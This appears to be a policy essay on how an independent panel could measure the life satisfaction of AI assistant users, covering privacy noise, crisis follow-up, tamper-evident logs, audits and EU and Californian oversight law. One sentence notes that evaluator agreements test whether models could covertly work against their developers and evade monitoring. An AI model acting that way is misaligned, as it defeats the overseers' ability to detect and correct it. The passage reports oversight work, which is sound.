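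Sentinel, the FDA's drug-safety system, leaves patient records with the insurers and hospitals that take part, which arrange them in a common format. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug is followed by more strokes than an alternative, a coordinating centre sends every organisation the same program. Each one runs it on its own computers and returns summary figures, which the centre combines.

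This works because an insurer's records can show both that a patient got the drug and that she later had a stroke. In the panel, the developer would hold the usage data and the survey body would hold the ratings, so neither could run a program that compared them. They would first need either a secure setting for both files or cryptographic methods that calculate a joint result without revealing either file. Queries would be more useful if several developers had panels, because researchers could send the same program to each panel's secure setting and compare the assistants.

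### How much noise hides one answer

Even averages can reveal one person's rating. Suppose a custodian publishes an average of 7.0 for 20 users in a small country. One of them withdraws, and the custodian publishes a new average of 7.26 for the remaining 19. The total has fallen from 140 to 138, so anyone who knows who left can work out that she rated her life 2.

Differential privacy guards against this by adding enough random noise to each published figure that one person's answer can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) protect people more. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. If a snoop then knows everyone else's rating and thinks the last person is equally likely to have answered 0 or 10, the snoop can be at most 73% sure which it was after seeing the published average.

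The amount of noise depends on how far one person can move the average. In a group of 1,000, someone who answers 10 instead of 0 moves it by 0.01 points. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution whose standard deviation is √2 times that shift, divided by ε. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.014 points. In a group of 20, one person can move the average by half a point, so the standard deviation rises to about 0.7 points.

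| People in the group | Sampling error | Privacy noise (ε = 1) | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.06 |
| 250 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For whole versions of the assistant, the noise added to protect people barely reduces precision, and the panel can still detect a gap of about 0.18. For a group of 20 people, the noise would hide most effects, although an average of 20 ratings wasn't precise to begin with. The noise is most troublesome for mid-sized groups such as 50 heavy users, where it is as large as the sampling error. A custodian that wants more precise results for such a group should invite more of its members.

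The protection weakens as the custodian publishes more about the same people. If each person answers four questions and the custodian publishes each average at ε = 1, the total ε is 4. Someone trying to tell whether a person gave the lowest answer to all four questions or the highest could then be up to 98% sure. Keeping the total at 1 means publishing each average at ε = 0.25, which raises the noise for 1,000 people to 0.057, nearly as large as the sampling error. The custodian also has to draw the noise for each average once and reuse it, because anyone who could request the same average 100 times with fresh noise could average most of the noise away.

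Differential privacy protects what the custodian publishes. It does nothing for ratings that someone steals from the database or obtains with a subpoena.

### Whether people answer differently depending on who asks

People are generally more willing to admit drug use and other embarrassing things on a form they fill in themselves than to an interviewer, and they tend to report lower well-being on the form. Promises of confidentiality seem to help a little when the questions are sensitive. These findings concern how the questions are asked and what is promised, rather than who asks. No experiment seems to have asked users of an AI assistant the same questions in the name of its developer and in the name of a university.

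People's behavior suggests that they care who holds their data. During 23andMe's bankruptcy, about 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts. They were reacting to a possible sale of their DNA data, which is a more serious matter than a survey, and the customers who stayed may not have heard about it.

The developer's name could raise or lower the panel's average. Enthusiasts might be more willing to reply to the developer, but so might people who want to complain. Some people might hide how much they rely on the assistant if they expected the developer to read their answers.

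The panel could test this by having the developer survey 1,000 randomly chosen users and a university survey another 1,000. Each would have to keep the answers it collected, since putting a university's name on the developer's survey would deceive people. A gap in life satisfaction wouldn't show which group had been more candid, because nobody knows the true figures. But both surveys could also ask people how many hours they had used the assistant that week, and their answers could be checked against the logs in the secure setting. If people understated their hours more to the developer than to the university, that would be decent evidence that they were less frank with the developer.

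### When an answer signals danger

Some people who answer will be in serious trouble. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 12 in every 1,000 will be 2 or lower, or 24 a month if the panel questions 2,000 people each month. Most of them are probably not in danger, and some people who are in danger will answer 7. A low rating is therefore an unreliable sign of danger, but the custodian can't reasonably ignore it.

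The panel has no counterpart to a trial's doctors, so someone else has to respond when a person reports distress. Ethics committees usually expect researchers who ask about distress to have a plan for this. The research body is best placed to carry out the plan because it runs the form and can contact the person. Its contract should name a clinician to respond and set a time limit for doing so. A trust could check that the clinician is in place and has enough time for the work.

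The developer shouldn't receive a person's name unless that person agrees. People answered on the understanding that the assistant wouldn't see what they said, so the developer shouldn't have it raise the subject in the next conversation, even to help.

The form should show everyone a crisis line number, so that help doesn't depend on scoring below a threshold. It could also let anyone who gives a very low rating tick a box to request a call. The research body shouldn't ask directly about suicidal thoughts unless someone reads the answers the same day. The invitation should include who reads the answers, how soon, and when the custodian would tell someone else without the respondent's permission.

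Some people will give a higher rating to avoid a phone call. If all 24 raised their answers by two points, the month's average would rise by only about 0.02, so the panel can offer the calls without distorting its results much. Analysts in the secure setting may also notice a worrying pattern, such as someone's rating falling sharply as their use rose, without knowing who the person is. The rules should let analysts pass the person's code to the clinician, and only the clinician should be able to ask the trust and the survey body to trace it.

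## How could outsiders check the custodian?

The rules that keep individual ratings private also make it easier for a custodian to change them unnoticed, whether that custodian is a developer, a university or a trust. A researcher may want a striking result, and a trust's staff may delete ratings they believe are careless. Outsiders therefore need a way to check any custodian, and each of the five jobs needs a different record, kept where the custodian can't rewrite it.

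| Job | What could go wrong | Record that would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing respondents | Unhappy users never get an invitation | The full list of users and the details of the random draw |
| Hosting the questions | Users of one version see a different form | A dated copy of every form, showing which users got it |
| Storing the answers | Someone deletes or changes low ratings | A second copy that came straight from respondents, or a tamper-evident log |
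| Analysing | The analyst tries many comparisons and reports the best | A plan registered before the answers came in, and the analysis code |
| Publishing | Bad months never appear | A public list of every version surveyed, with a due date for each result |

### People who were never invited

Suppose the average rating across all users would be 7, but the 5% with the lowest ratings, who average 3, never get an invitation. The other 95% average (7 − 0.05 × 3) / 0.95, or about 7.2. Every rating in the database is genuine, so an auditor who compared two copies of it would find nothing wrong.

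A developer couldn't pick out exactly those users without knowing their ratings, but it could guess the ratings from their conversations. If its guesses correlated at 0.5 with the actual ratings, it would have to leave out about a tenth of its users to raise the average by the same 0.2. It might even leave people out from kindness, for example by not surveying those who had recently talked about suicide.

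To check the list, an auditor can find some users without the developer's help, perhaps through a general population survey, and ask their permission to look them up on it. If the list lacks 5% of users and the auditor looks up 60 typical ones, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. Some will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a second e-mail address, so the developer should get a chance to explain. The auditor could also seek out people who gave up the assistant or say it made their lives worse, since a biased list is most likely to lack them.

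Outsiders could also make a cruder check by comparing the list's total with published user numbers. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, but that figure covers only ChatGPT's search function.

The custodian should fix the list before it draws names, and base the draw on a number nobody could have known in advance, such as the next national lottery result. An auditor with the list and the number can repeat the draw and should get the same names. To check the form, the auditor can add a few of its own e-mail addresses to the batch for each version and compare the forms that arrive. The analysts would have to remove any answers from those addresses.

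### An append-only log

An append-only log is a record that people can add to but can't change or delete entries from without leaving evidence. It relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. With a common method called SHA-256, changing a 3 to a 4 in the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash as the original.

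For the panel, the log could work like this:

1. A woman rates her life 3. The form adds a long random number to her answer and calculates a hash of the two together. It gives her a receipt with the hash and the random number, which the custodian signs digitally so that it can't later deny issuing it.
2. The server adds her hash to the end of the log. It also calculates a running hash from her entry and the previous running hash, so each running hash depends on everything before it.
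3. Every evening, the custodian publishes the day's hashes and the latest running hash. A university library and a users' group save dated copies.
4. The ratings and random numbers stay private. At the end of the month, an auditor recalculates every hash from the stored ratings, in a secure setting, and compares the results with the library's copy.

The random number protects her privacy. There are only eleven possible ratings, so without it anyone could calculate all eleven hashes and see which one matched hers.

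If the custodian later changes a user's rating from 3 to 5, the rating no longer matches its hash in the log. If it deletes the rating, the log contains a hash with no matching rating. If it adds a backdated 9, every later running hash changes. An auditor who finds no mismatch knows that the stored ratings are the ones the custodian had logged by each evening's publication. Two outside copies are better than one because the custodian could otherwise show different logs to different people.

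The log can't prove that the ratings were collected and entered properly. A custodian could drop a low rating before logging it, invent a respondent, invite the wrong people or ask a leading question, and the log would show no errors.

Receipts help people detect ratings that go missing before they reach the log. Suppose the custodian discards 50 low ratings on arrival. If each of those people has a one-in-twenty chance of looking for their hash in the published list, there is a 92% chance that at least one will notice the omission, and the signed receipt proves the complaint is genuine. But the woman could also use her receipt to prove to others that she answered 3. A controlling husband could demand to see it, and a developer that wanted to buy high ratings could ask for proof before paying. The custodian could prevent this by keeping the random number to itself, but then she could confirm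 only that her answer was in the log, not that it was still a 3.

People's right to withdraw their ratings also makes the log harder to check. If someone asks for their rating to be deleted, the custodian can erase the rating and the random number but leave the hash in place. A dishonest custodian could then delete 50 ratings and claim that users had withdrawn them, so an auditor should check that each hash without a rating has a matching withdrawal request.

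### Comparing two copies

A log is less necessary if an independent body receives respondents' answers directly, as the European Medicines Agency expects in drug trials, because an auditor can compare that body's copy with the custodian's.

If someone has altered 1% of the stored ratings, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration. Each rating has a 0.99 chance of being intact, so the chance that all 300 are intact is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. These odds are about the same whether the panel has 24,000 ratings or a million.

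This is a stricter test than the panel needs. Changing 1% of the ratings from 2 to 8 would raise the average by only 0.06. A custodian who changed 5s to 7s would have to alter a tenth of the ratings to raise the average by 0.2, and an auditor would then need to compare only about 30 ratings to have the same chance of finding an altered one.

To find deleted ratings, the auditor should draw some records from the independent copy and look for them in the custodian's database, since a sample drawn from the database can't include ratings that have been deleted from it. The reverse check would reveal invented ones. If both copies are electronic, a computer can compare all the records almost as easily as a sample of 300. Sampling is more useful when the only independent source is the respondents' own memory or receipts.

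### Plans, code and a second team

To check the analysis, outsiders need to know what the analyst planned before seeing the answers. A registered plan is a dated document, filed with an outside registry, that lists the main comparison, the rules for excluding answers and any groups the analyst will examine separately. If the plan names a single group instead of letting the analyst search twenty, the chance of finding a false improvement falls from about 40% to 2.5%. If the analyst wants to test all twenty, the plan can keep the overall chance at roughly 2.5% by requiring a gap about one and a half times as large in each group.

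A monthly panel could use one standing plan, with any change applying only to months that had not begun. The plan should include due dates for results. If the public list shows twelve versions and only six results have appeared, anyone can see that six are missing, though the custodian may have a good explanation.

Analysts often have reasons to depart from an analysis plan, and a vague plan leaves them plenty of room to choose. If the custodian publishes the analysis code, readers can see those choices, including exactly which answers the code removes. The ratings are private, but the custodian could publish a file of invented answers in the same format so that outsiders could at least confirm that the code runs.

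A second team could work with the real ratings in the secure setting, and should take them from the independent copy. It would first run the published code to confirm that it produces the published averages. It would then write its own analysis from the plan, without looking at the first team's. If its averages differ from the published ones, the plan probably left something open, such as which answer to keep when somebody replied twice.

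*JAMA*'s editor thought second analyses rarely changed much, so repeating every month's work would probably waste money. The panel could instead re-analyse a few months, chosen at random after the custodian has published their results. If the custodian had manipulated three months in a year, a random sample of four would include at least one of them about three times in four.

### Which product were people using?

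Even a correct average can mislead if the developer changes the assistant during the survey without saying so, as Meta changed Facebook's feed during the 2020 election study. If a change halfway through the month raises life satisfaction by 0.4, the month's average rises by about 0.2, which describes neither the old assistant nor the new one.

The custodian can look for a jump in ratings by comparing the 500 answers before a suspected change with the 500 after it. This comparison would detect a rise of 0.4 almost nine times in ten, but a rise of 0.2 only about a third of the time. The custodian also needs the developer's release records, because otherwise it would have to guess the date of the change. These records should cover both the model and the written instructions the developer gives the assistant, since new instructions can suddenly change its tone. The developer could publish a hash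 of each version on the day it goes live and keep a working copy. An auditor could later check the saved copy against the hash, but couldn't confirm that users had talked to that version.

Outsiders can test whether the assistant's behaviour has changed by sending it the same questions every day from ordinary accounts. If 30% of replies to 200 questions about personal problems contained praise for the user one week and 45% did the next, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. But new test accounts won't reveal a change that affects only people who have used the assistant for months, and the developer might recognise the accounts.

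### Article 40 and ChatGPT

All of these checks need the developer's cooperation at some point, and the law gives outsiders only limited ways to force it. The strongest is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI assistant with that status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

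Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a regulator request a company's data to study "systemic risks" or to judge what the company is doing about them. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* includes harm to users' physical and mental well-being among those risks. Article 40(12) gives researchers without vetting a narrower right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

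It is less clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many people chat with ChatGPT without triggering a web search. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging, so it might also treat ChatGPT's search and chat separately. They also see a case for counting chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission has said it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable, but that doesn't settle what researchers may request.

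If chat is covered, a vetted researcher could reasonably ask OpenAI for self-ratings it already holds, or for its records of when the product changed. Article 40 wouldn't oblige OpenAI to start asking users about their lives, and it doesn't help outsiders check a university or trust that holds the ratings. It also gives researchers no right to data from an assistant that hasn't been designated, though Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* advises any large service with web search to prepare for designation.

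The DSA also requires a yearly outside audit of how the company assesses and reduces these risks. An auditor could ask OpenAI what evidence it has about users' well-being, which might be awkward to answer if the company had no ratings to show. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue.

### State laws on auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from January 2029, and the governor has since ordered officials to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. An auditor may not take a job if a financial or business interest could be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not review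 its own earlier work, and it must keep its reports for ten years.

These are sensible rules for whoever checks the panel, but the laws don't require any developer to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the audits they govern test whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. Such an audit wouldn't cover adults' life-satisfaction ratings unless another law made those ratings part of compliance. Illinois SB 315, another state measure on AI audits, may have the same gap, because an auditor can test a developer's safety controls without seeing what users say about their lives.

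California's SB 1119 is closer to the subject. It requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Such an audit might well consider children's moods or friendships, but it isn't a survey, and most of the panel's respondents would be adults.

### Evaluators inside the companies

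Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

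By mid-October Anthropic had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute them. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

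OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations. Their tasks include testing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Critics said the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. An AI safety researcher told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme didn't meet Altman's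 pledge.

None of the announced work concerns how users' lives are going. Anthropic's staff are not allowed to share customer data with METR, which would probably rule out sharing individual self-ratings. The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should examine a company with which they do other significant business.

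METR's earlier work at Anthropic, which the company describes as separate from the September pledge, shows that inside access can reveal what outsiders could not learn from a public report alone. METR spent about eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It also compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

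Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

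A contract for checking the panel could require the same kind of table and allow far fewer redactions. An average life-satisfaction score does not help a competitor build a better model, so the auditor should need to withhold only details that might identify a respondent. The developer may have a fair claim to keep its release records confidential, but the auditor could still publish the date of each change and say whether the developer disclosed it at the time.
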